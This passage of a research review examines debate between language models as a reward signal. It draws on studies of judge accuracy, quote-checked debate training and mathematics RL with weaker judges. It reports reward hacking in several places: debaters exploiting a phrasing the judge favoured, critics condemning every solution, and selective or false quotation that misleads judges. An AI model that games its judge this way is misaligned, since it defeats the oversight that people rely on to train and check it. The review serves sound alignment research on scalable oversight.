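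Even so, 8.6 points is a large gain for a policy in training. With a judge as accurate as the people in the COVID-19 debates, checking a citation would add 0.07 to the proposer's average reward, while a persuasive style would add about 0.086 without any checking. The proposer would still have an incentive to check, since the style would lower *d* and *f* by similar amounts, but reinforcement learning would favour the style at least as strongly as checking.

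Participants were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. However, the true side spoke first in two of the mysteries and second in the other two, so the difference could also be because two of the mysteries were easier.

### AI judges

A training run needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so the judge will usually be a model. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge the same debates. The five commercial models already answered between 84.9% and 92.9% of the questions correctly before reading a debate, presumably because the facts were in their training data. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly with the debates, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

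The commercial models gained less from debate than people did, but all of them finished with an accuracy of 79% or above, compared with 57.6% for people. A reward depends on final accuracy, so on these questions the models would give a better training signal than people, with or without a debate.

The researchers then tried to simulate mistaken people by instructing AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected few of these judges. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, rising from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong reasons. Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds and beliefs. Those judges reached 78.5% accuracy after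 debate, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a persona and 70.1% for people.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Elasky and colleagues turn this idea into something developers can measure in advance.

### The critic has to classify better than the judge

The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 visual grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. A program could check every answer. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution, a second copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, so this was not adversarial debate. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own solution and no critic replied.

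Debate helped three of the five pairings of debater and judge. To explain the difference, the researchers compared how well the critic and the judge each sorted right answers from wrong ones, with the judge seeing only the answer. The critic was clearly better in the three successful pairings, but about equal to the judge in the other two, so there the judge had nothing to gain by listening. In every pairing, a model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

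The judge also had to do its own checking. In the successful pairings, judges that reached the right verdict had nearly always worked through the solution themselves. The judge from the gpt-oss family of open models did so in 67% to 82% of such cases when it heard only the proposer, but in just 16% to 31% when a critic was present. It summarised the critic's claims instead. There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show which condition matters more, or whether both simply reflect more capable models.

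Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals barely changed the verdicts. This means the procedure needs little compute, but it also raises the question of what the judge based its verdicts on. For the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this gap arises because critics err on harder problems, but the researchers acknowledge that the judge was probably approving whatever the critic decided much of the time.

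This limits what the result implies for adversarial training. When a critic is free to agree, its disagreement alone gives the judge useful information. That information is lost when the critic is rewarded for winning, because the critic will attack every answer and the judge has to assess its arguments.

### The dispute over metrics

Elasky and colleagues reported their results in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a verdict is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of those verdicts that are right) and recall (of the answers that should get that verdict, the share that do). In an online discussion of the work, a researcher who had run earlier debate experiments objected that this metric could unfairly favour debate, because judges in a consultancy tend to agree with the proposer and macro-F1 penalises one-sided verdicts.

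If debate merely made a judge approve fewer answers, its macro-F1 could rise even if it got no better at telling right from wrong. Suppose half of the answers are right, and two judges approve answers at random, one 50% of the time and the other 90%. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but macro-F1 is 0.50 for the first and about 0.40 for the second.

The researchers replied that accuracy has the opposite fault when most answers are right. In one of their logic settings, a judge that always agreed with the proposer would be 60.8% accurate without detecting a single error, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.378. They accepted that macro-F1 depends on how often the judge approves, and recalculated their results to measure the effect. For the stronger Qwen pairing on code, random judges with the same approval rates as the real ones would have a macro-F1 of 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. The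 difference in approval rates therefore accounts for about one point of debate's 14-point gain over consultancy.

They also calculated Youden's J, which is the share of right answers that the judge approves minus the share of wrong answers that it approves. A judge that decides without looking at the answers scores zero, however often it approves them. J equals *d* − *f*, so it bears most directly on whether a reward favours checking. The table gives the gains of debate over consultancy. Its last column doubles the researchers' figures for balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones.

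| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1 (points) | Accuracy (points) | *d* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +7.6 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +10.8 | +0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +10.9 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +1.3 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.01 |

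The objection was sound, but the main finding still holds. The same three pairings benefit on every measure, with large gains in *d* − *f*. The result in the first row is sensitive to the judge's prompt, though, and the macro-F1 gain shrank to 7.3 points with simpler wording.

The measured benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. The researchers later added mathematics problems, where debate beat consultancy for the gpt-oss pairing. But that judge's macro-F1 was 0.746 after a full debate and 0.750 when it read the proposer's solution without any argument. The proposer's defence of its own solution had misled the judge, and debate only reversed that effect. Ordinary RLAIF often includes no such defence, so a judge that reads only the answer is a fairer baseline for training.

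### More roles, more votes or a larger model

A debate uses several model calls for each verdict, and developers could use those calls in other ways. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on 300 real-world claims. For each claim, the researchers gave every procedure the same mix of relevant passages and passages about other claims. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information".

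Their multi-role procedure, the Tribunal, resembles a debate but does not reward winning. Two models propose findings for and against the claim, each with a quotation. A program confirms that the quotations are in the packet. An auditor model then reads each quotation without knowing which side it is meant to support, and a program derives the verdict from the findings that pass these checks. If none pass, the Tribunal abstains.

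| Procedure | Correct out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One 9-billion-parameter judge | 186 |
| One 27-billion-parameter judge | 156 |
| Vote of five by the smaller judge | 196 |
| Tribunal of the smaller model | 164 |
| Smaller judge, overruled by the Tribunal when it reaches a verdict | 195 |

The larger judge did worse because it returned an undecided verdict on about half of the claims. When it decided, it was right 81% of the time, against 75% for the smaller judge. If a training run counted an undecided verdict as a loss, 61 of the 105 supported claims would go unrewarded with the larger judge and 33 with the smaller one. The result does not establish a general rule about size, because Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the judge's prompt on the smaller model, ran all the models in compressed form and switched off their reasoning. It does mean that developers should test a judge on the kind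 of evidence it will be given before assuming that a larger one is safer.

Repeating the question and taking a vote helped as much as adding roles. Reordering the passages alone changed whether the verdict was right on 8% of the claims, and voting averages out some of that noise. Kenton and colleagues did the same by running their judge eight times. Within the Tribunal, the outcome depended mostly on the auditor. Two hearings with the same auditor ended the same way on at least 85% of the claims, even when different models had proposed the findings.

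One hearing, on the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, involved a citation error. The researchers had removed all the relevant evidence, and both proposers accurately quoted a passage from an unrelated news story that mentioned "a prank website called React 365". The auditor accepted the quotation as grounds for doubting the claim, and the Tribunal ruled the claim refuted. A larger auditor rejected the same quotation.

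Deliberative debate can make models less accurate. Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that their multiagent method, described earlier, made generated biographies of computer scientists more factual, but in a 2024 attempt to replicate the result, the models deferred to each other too easily. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) that models abandoned correct answers for incorrect ones after reading their peers' reasoning, and that accuracy could fall even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

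Discussion can lead panels of AI judges to abandon correct answers. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate before ruling. A copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones, although with three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel could be due to chance. Requiring the copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Separate votes are therefore a safer basis for a reward than a discussion among copies of one judge.

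### When a verdict is accurate enough to train on

Debate is most likely to improve the verdict when the critic knows something the judge does not and the judge can confirm it. Checking citations can meet this condition more easily than most tasks, because a judge who can search the same index as the critic can confirm in one step that a reference is invented. It is harder to confirm whether a real source supports the claim, as the React 365 hearing showed.

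The judge must also treat true and false citations differently enough to make checking worthwhile. Before training, developers can measure *d* and *f* using the critic they intend to train and citations they know to be true or false. They can then compare the results with those of the same judge reading the answer alone. Because the required accuracy rises as the policy improves, a judge that is accurate enough at the start of training may not remain so.

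When Carro and colleagues kept only the human verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, though only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. A training run could discard low-confidence verdicts, if a model judge's confidence proves equally informative. Telling the judge what to look at may also help. In the detective stories, participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether instructing people to focus on physical evidence would improve their verdicts.

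All of these measurements need to be repeated as the policy trains, because the debaters had not yet learned what this judge gets wrong when the measurements were made.

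## Training debaters to argue from quoted text

The studies in the previous section tested debaters that had never trained against their judge. Among the studies that do train debaters, those whose task most resembles citing sources use QuALITY, the reading questions from the earlier tests. Again, only the debaters can read the passage, usually a short story. One defends the correct answer to a question, the other defends a wrong answer, and both quote the passage to persuade the judge.

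A judge that cannot see the passage cannot tell a real quotation from an invented one, so a program checks them. Debaters put their quotations between tags, and the program searches the passage for the exact words. It marks a quotation as verified if it finds a match and as unverified or invalid otherwise, and the judge sees these marks in the speeches. Without this check, debaters may invent quotations, and the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained against a weakened judge routinely did.

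In the citation example, checking was worthwhile when *q*(*d* − *f*) > *c*. If the judge acts on the marks, the program brings *d* close to 1 for invented quotations. It can also raise *f*, because an exact match rejects a genuine quotation with a small copying error. The effort of checking, *c*, is close to zero because the whole passage is in the debater's prompt. The reward therefore strongly favours accurate copying, but copying from a text in the prompt is much easier than finding out whether a half-remembered paper exists.

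### Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiments

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes early experiments at Anthropic with fine-tuned versions of its Claude 2 model. The team reduced each question's four possible answers to two and used 1,586 questions for training and 500 for testing. Models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The debate was still adversarial, but neither debater could point out faults in the other's evidence.

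The team instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations. To choose an answer, the judge model gives each option a raw score, called a logit. The winning argument's reward was the difference between the two logits, and the losing argument's reward was the negative of that. With logits of 2.0 and 0.5, for example, the rewards would be +1.5 and −1.5. One model wrote both arguments and learned from both through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

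When the judge stayed fixed, the debater learned a form of judge hacking. It began its case for a wrong answer by conceding that the right one might seem correct "at first glance", a phrasing that the judge favored. The problem went away when the team trained the judge alongside the debater to predict the correct answers. This fix requires known correct answers, so to use it for citations, developers would need a collection of references that they already know to be sound or faulty.

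Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on the test questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, which trained on the same questions but never saw the arguments, stayed at about 67%. Each version of the first judge judged the same set of debaters, so the rise comes from training the judge. The debaters also got better at winning, but the judge was not clearly more accurate when both debaters were stronger.

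The amount of quoted material stayed roughly constant throughout training. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and got the rough impression that the debater was learning to find better evidence for its side, which was wrong half the time.

### Preference training with a smaller model

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to imitate 2,574 speeches by people and by GPT-4, then trained it further with a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other, while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting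 point. Unlike PPO, it learns from a prepared set of comparisons, so it does not have to generate new responses at each update.

To produce the pairs, the model debated a copy of itself over two rounds. Whenever it was one side's turn, it wrote two versions of the speech, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's score, *r*, was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates containing the speech. Standard DPO records only which speech scored higher. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by training the model towards a preference for speech 0 over speech 1 of

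σ(7(*r*₀ − *r*₁)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the judge's confidence is 0.80 after one speech and 0.60 after the other, the target is 0.80. If the two confidences are 0.61 and 0.60, the target is only 0.52, so a small difference that may be noise has little effect. Standard DPO would treat the preference as certain in both cases.

Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, so the training never compares a true answer with a false one. It can make the model more persuasive or better at using evidence, but it does not reward the model for choosing the true answer.

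The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts. The researchers tested the debaters on 433 questions. The trained model won 67% of debates against the average of all the versions saved during training, compared with 31% for the model that had only imitated speeches. The trained model won 82.5% of debates between the two. When copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained model than with the imitation-only one.

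Training a consultant made it more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. The judge accepted the consultant's answer 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards.

Averaged over all stages of training, the judge's accuracy was 68% with one consultant and 77% with debate. But it was 75% when the judge read cases from two consultants, one for each answer, who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Arnesen and colleagues also trained separate models for one-round debates, which allow no replies, and the judge was as accurate with these as with two-round debates. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading evidence for both answers, and they found little sign that rebuttals affected the verdict.

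The case for debate training depends on rebuttal, but in these experiments a program exposed the false quotations. A gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that a critic could have exposed them.

Training against an opponent seemed to improve the arguments themselves. In the one-round format, the judge reads the same kind of material whether the two speeches come from debaters or consultants. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with models trained as debaters, although the difference was not statistically significant for the final version of the consultant.

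### What an increase in quotation shows

The trained debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of the imitation-only model. Consultants used 70% fewer quotations after training, although this result varied so much that it was barely significant. Almost all (98%) of the material that the trained consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first speech. The debaters' methods also worked on an ordinary GPT-4o judge that they had not trained against. Their win rates with this judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with the training judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants.

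Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported assertion looks weaker beside an opponent's evidence, so debaters learn to supply evidence of their own. This plausibly explains the difference between debaters and consultants, but the fall in the consultants' quotations may be partly due to formatting. In one published transcript, the trained consultant put a line from the story in ordinary quotation marks instead of the tags that the program detects. If the researchers counted only tagged text, they would have missed that line.

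An increase in quotation does not show that the debaters learned to check their sources, because the program labels invented quotations before the judge reads them, whether or not the debaters have learned to check. A better measure would be the share of attempted quotations that fail the program's check, before and after training. Neither Radhakrishnan nor Arnesen and colleagues report this share. Even if it fell, the model might only have become better at copying. Removing the program and measuring the share again would show whether the model still quoted accurately without the check.

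One of the published debates also contains false statements about the story outside the quotation tags. The debaters argued over whether a man wanted to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. In its first speech, before it could see anything its opponent had written, one trained debater claimed that two of its own verified quotations were not in the story. In its second speech, it made the same claim about its opponent's quotation, then quoted the same line itself. The program had verified the line both times.

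The other debater claimed that the man had a "steadfast commitment to marriage". As evidence, it quoted a long, genuine passage in which he kicks a broken elevator door and limps home. The passage adds to the count of quoted words but doesn't support the claim.

These examples show that a debater trained with a quote checker can still make false statements about what a text contains, even when the whole text is in its prompt. They come from one debate, so they are not evidence of how common such errors are.

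### Genuine quotations that mislead

A debater can also mislead the judge by choosing which genuine passages to quote. Radhakrishnan published three debates by the strongest version of the model, and the side defending the wrong answer used verified quotations in all three.

One question asked where a character called Dan took another, Blote, in a flying machine. The correct answer was a prison. One debater argued for a wrong answer, a time machine factory, and had three verified quotations, including one in which Dan directs Blote to a company called Time, Incorporated. The other debater explained that Dan had made up the factory, and quoted his remark on arrival, "This is where they do time". The program marked that quotation as unverified, possibly because of a small copying error. A judge who followed the instructions would have had to discount this quotation, the best evidence for the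 prison, and trust the three for the factory.

In another debate, about the most foolproof way for a US president to have an affair, both debaters quoted the same sentences. The passage concluded that an affair was barely possible and extremely risky. One debater used this to argue for a hotel room with a connecting door, and the other to argue for getting the wife's permission. The program could confirm that the words were in the passage, but not which answer they supported.

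For the same reason, a quote checker would not flag a proposer that supported its claim about homocysteine with an exact quote from a real paper on vitamin K and osteocalcin.

Human debaters have argued from quoted text for decades. In American policy debate, students argue about a government policy using prepared pieces of evidence called cards. A card has a one-sentence claim, called the tag, followed by a full citation and an extract from the source. The debater underlines the important parts of the extract and highlights the words to read aloud. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz et al., 2024) collects more than 3.5 million cards from high school and college debates between 2014 and 2022.

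This format does not prevent selective quotation, but opponents can detect it by reading the text around the highlighted words. Roush and colleagues describe the tag as a biased summary and note that debaters often write it first, then look for a source to fit it. A model works in the same order if it decides on a claim and then looks for a reference.

The US National Speech & Debate Association, which organises school competitions, prohibits debaters from citing evidence that the original source does not contain (*Debate Evidence Rules 2015 2016*, 2015). It also bans ellipses inside a quotation unless they appear in the original, so a debater may skip words when speaking but must keep them in the written text. A program could enforce both rules.

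The association's *High School Event Rules Manual* (2022) describes a violation that would be much harder to detect automatically. A "straw argument" is a position that an author describes to reject it, and a debater breaks the rule by presenting it as the author's own view. Suppose a paper states that homocysteine blocks the vitamin K-dependent step and then explains why this is wrong. A proposer that quotes only the first statement would pass an exact-match check, and the judge would need the rest of the paper to notice the misrepresentation.

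The association also makes accusations risky. According to its *Evidence Violation Protest Form*, a debater who files a formal protest wins or loses the round on the judge's decision about the evidence. A debater who only has doubts can instead ask the judge to disregard the evidence.

The critic in the earlier training example faces no such penalty. A training rule modelled on the protest could subtract reward from the critic when a program disproves its accusation. The quote checker could have disproved the accusation in the debate about the girlfriend, for example. Fewer false accusations would then succeed, which would lower *f* and strengthen the incentive to check.

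The cards themselves are a less obvious source of training data for honest citation. Roush and colleagues fine-tuned models on them to summarise evidence, but did not train the models through debate. They scored the summaries partly by word overlap with the debaters' own tags, and had GPT-4o rate how well the summaries supported the argument. A one-sided summary can score well on both measures, so neither shows whether the source supports the claim.

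### Scoring debates by web search

Checking only the quotations leaves a speech's other claims unchecked. In *InspireDebate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to score all the factual claims in a debate. A language model splits each speech into claims, writes web searches for them, and labels each claim true, false or unknown based on the results. The speech's "fact authenticity" is the share of claims labelled true. They prompt the model to rely on its own knowledge when a search finds nothing, so errors in that knowledge can affect the score.

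Fact authenticity is one of six parts of an overall score, along with logical validity, emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance. The researchers first trained four small models on debate examples written by GPT-4o. The models then debated 510 topics, and the researchers used DPO to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The preferences came from the overall score, not from a verdict on who had won. The method is therefore closer to a direct factuality reward mixed with a reward for rhetoric than to the adversarial debate reward described earlier.

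The final models could also search the web while debating. On 100 new topics, fact authenticity rose for all four, and so did ratings by human judges:

| Model | Automatic score, before and after | Human rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.621 → 0.786 | 0.617 → 0.782 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.467 → 0.727 | 0.446 → 0.730 |
| Phi, 3.6 billion | 0.621 → 0.813 | 0.644 → 0.696 |
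| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8 billion | 0.706 → 0.820 | 0.797 → 0.813 |

These gains combine the effects of the training and the web search. Wang and colleagues measured each effect separately for the Llama model, using an "objective" score that averages fact authenticity and logical validity. The original model scored 0.448. DPO alone raised this to 0.505, while web search alone raised it to 0.573. Much of the improvement could therefore come from giving the model better information rather than from training it.

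Rewarding factual accuracy alone did not help. With the GPT-4o examples and web search but no DPO, the Llama model's objective score was 0.643. Adding DPO based on the full six-part score raised it to 0.704, but DPO based only on fact authenticity lowered it to 0.615. DPO based only on emotional appeal gave 0.650. Wang and colleagues list fact authenticity among the rewards that brought the largest improvements, but these figures do not support that. The differences are small and could be noise. The researchers also report only the average for this comparison, so fact authenticity may have risen while logical validity fell.

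A policy could also raise its score by adding obvious truths to a speech. A speech with five true claims and five false ones scores 0.5, and adding ten more true claims raises that to 0.75 even though the five false ones remain.

No independent measure confirmed the gains in factual accuracy. The human ratings rose for every model, but only from 0.797 to 0.813 for the DeepSeek model. The raters' instructions defined fact authenticity as the proportion of claims verified as true but included no procedure for verifying them, so the raters may have judged how plausible a speech sounded. In a separate comparison of the automatic scores with human judgements, fact authenticity had the weakest correlation of the six parts, at 0.23. Wang and colleagues did not test the trained models on an outside factuality benchmark or on ordinary questions outside a debate.

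## Reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics with a weaker judge

In the quotation experiments, each debater had to defend an assigned answer, so training could not teach a model to choose the true one. Two research groups have trained debaters on mathematics problems, where the proposer picks its own answer and gets a higher reward if the judge accepts it. Both groups measured how often the proposer's final answer was right and how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, but neither measured hallucination.

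Mathematics suits these experiments because competition problems have known answers. Researchers can withhold the answers during training, reward the model using only the judge's verdicts, and then use the answers to check whether a rising reward comes from better mathematics or from fooling the judge. Withholding the answers simulates tasks that have no answer key, such as summarising a long document or doing open-ended research. If the only goal were to improve the model's mathematics, researchers would use RLVR, which rewards correct answers directly.

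### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. They used a random half of the problems for training and the rest for validation. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

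The researchers compared four ways of producing the reward. In the baseline, the judge read only the proposer's solution. In the second condition it also read one critique, and in the third a critique and a rebuttal. In all three, the reward was the average of eight votes. The fourth condition, RLVR, served as an approximate ceiling.

### Measuring whether the judge is being fooled

Because accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts nearly everything, Kenton and colleagues instead tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth:

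MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The table shows three invented judges, each ruling on 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

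| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 of 70 | 8 of 30 | 0.68 | 82% | 0.58 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 69 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 0.94 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Fooled by the critic | 20 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.21 | 49% | 0.28 |

The second judge's MCC is (69 × 5 − 25 × 1)/√(94 × 70 × 30 × 6) = 320/1,088, or 0.29. That is half the sound judge's MCC, though the second judge's accuracy is only eight points lower. The MCC falls by about as much when a critic persuades the judge to reject good answers, so it detects judge hacking by either player.

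The MCC is also closely related to the condition for checking a citation. If *d* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and *f* is the share of right answers that it rejects, the numerator of the MCC equals the number of right answers times the number of wrong answers times (*d* − *f*). When the MCC is zero, *d* equals *f*, and the reward no longer favours right answers.

### A small gain and a lasting one

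In the baseline, the MCC fell steadily as the reward rose. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy on the validation problems peaked as follows:

| Reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with one critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The researchers summarise the benefit as the share of the gap between the baseline and RLVR that debate closes. Using the unrounded figures, this is

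(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11/4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is less certain than it looks because the ceiling, the RLVR peak, comes from a single run. If the true peak were at the lower end of its interval, the same two-point gain would close about two thirds of the gap.

The two points are also uncertain. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, although the problem's difficulty affects them all. They also used the same validation answers to locate each run's peak and to measure its height. A run that stays near its best level for long has more chances to produce a lucky peak than one that soon declines, so this method may favour debate slightly.

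They consider what happened after the peak more important. Baseline accuracy declined with further training, while accuracy under debate stayed near its maximum. The baseline's reward keeps rising as its accuracy falls, so a developer who has no answer key and sees only the reward cannot tell when to stop. Stopping late under debate loses little accuracy. Someone training a model to write literature reviews would also lack an answer key, and finding the best version would mean checking the references in a sample of reviews from every stage of training.

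Slower learning could explain part of the difference. To keep training with two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. These changes would delay judge hacking even if the critic contributed nothing, and the researchers do not report a baseline trained at the lower rate.

Another of their tests suggests that this explanation is incomplete. They matched saved versions of the proposer against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer kept improving for about the first 40% of the run and the critic for about the first 25%, after which neither improved consistently. Validation accuracy levelled off at about the same time, so it seems to have stopped rising rather than just slowed down. The researchers do not know why it levels off below the RLVR result.

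They also found that judge hacking spreads easily to new questions. With RLVR, the reward was much higher on training problems than on validation ones, because some of what the policy learned applied only to problems it had seen. The gap was smaller when a judge gave the reward. Training on a fifth of the data widened this gap greatly for RLVR but only slightly for the baseline. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same whatever the question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some questions. If that is right, a policy that learns to raise its reward with official-looking references in one subject would probably do the same in others.

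Before debate, the experiments tested two simpler remedies that needed no critic. In the first, the judge chose between two solutions, and the policy learned to exploit this setup faster than it did the ordinary baseline. In the second, the proposer wrote short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and ended in worse reward hacking.

### Weaker judges and misleading prompts

To test the method with a larger gap in ability, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve a problem itself. The MCC then held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. Validation accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the policy trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and one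 critique. Adding a rebuttal did not improve results with the normal judge.

This contrasts with *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which reports no benefit from rebuttals among debaters that had not trained against their judge. Training may explain the difference, because a critic that has learned to attack every solution makes more false accusations for the proposer to answer. But adding the rebuttal also meant training three turns instead of two, which cut the share of each batch that trained the opening solution from half to about a third. This could also have slowed the hacking.

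In another set of runs, the researchers prompted the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. Its accuracy started much lower but rose during training to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. They think solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. When they also told the critic to mislead the handicapped judge, the judge made more mistakes, but the proposer's peak accuracy was similar to its peak in ordinary debate. They describe this as a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a deceptive habit learned in training.

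The reward also overrode the critic's instructions. Its standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because confirming them earned no reward. Developers therefore can't rely on a model to keep following a prompt such as "cite only sources you have checked" if the reward favours something else.

### Whether the critic has to learn

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a critic whose weights were frozen did no better than the baseline, and sometimes did worse. They concluded that the critic has to be trained alongside the proposer, though they give no figures for these runs. Freezing the critic would leave the whole batch for training the proposer and would avoid training the policy to make accusations.

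A different picture emerges from Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization*, which imitates training without changing any weights. The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual reasoning, then 50 critiques of each solution. A judge scored every combination. They then calculated which solution a proposer would submit if it drew *n* solutions at random, with replacement, and kept the one the judge scored highest. For a solution ranked *k*-th from the bottom among *N*, the probability of being chosen is

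(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With *N* = 50 and *n* = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% if the pick were random. Increasing *n* therefore puts more pressure on the judge, much as training does. Reversing the calculation gives a critic that picks the most damaging of several critiques.

When the judge had no critic, accuracy on the programming problems fell as the proposer selected harder against the judge. Adding a critic removed this drop, but a critic that chose the best of ten critiques was hardly more useful than one that wrote a single critique. Arcadia Alignment leaves open whether a stronger critic helps, since sampling noise could hide a small benefit and stronger pressure on the proposer might make a better critic necessary.

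The two results may be compatible. Choosing among 50 existing solutions cannot uncover a trick that the model almost never uses, but reinforcement learning can strengthen that trick over many updates until the model uses it on every question. A fixed critic might therefore work for selecting solutions but fail as a training reward. A direct test would train the same proposer against frozen and learning versions of the same critic.

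The critic had difficulty learning to criticise honestly. Kenton and colleagues ran two experiments in which they froze the proposer and used the known answers to train the critic. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could therefore often learn to recognise an error without being able to convince the judge of it. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge tended not to change its verdict.

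### Rising accuracy with a failing judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with openly available models and found that debate did not protect the judge. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, the main judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. They compared a proposer arguing alone, RLVR, and two forms of debate. The shorter debate had a solution and a critique, and the longer one added a rebuttal and then a closing statement from the critic.

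The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate did better than the unopposed proposer and worse than RLVR, as the researchers had predicted. But after about 50 training steps with the longer debate, the judge's verdicts matched the known answers much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge deferred to it. The same thing happened more slowly when a copy of Qwen was the judge.

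A proposer can improve even while the judge is rejecting its correct answers. The update compares each solution only with others to the same problem, so a low average score does no harm in itself. If the judge accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, for example, right answers still score better on average, and training still favours them.

However, the signal becomes very weak. If the judge gives one yes-or-no verdict on each solution in a group of four right and four wrong, it will reject all eight about 60% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.61), and the proposer learns nothing from those groups. In the citation example, *d* − *f* would be only 0.08, so a proposer with 30% false citations would gain 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024 by checking, less than the assumed penalty of 0.05 for checking. It would stop checking even though the judge still accepted true citations slightly more often than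 false ones.

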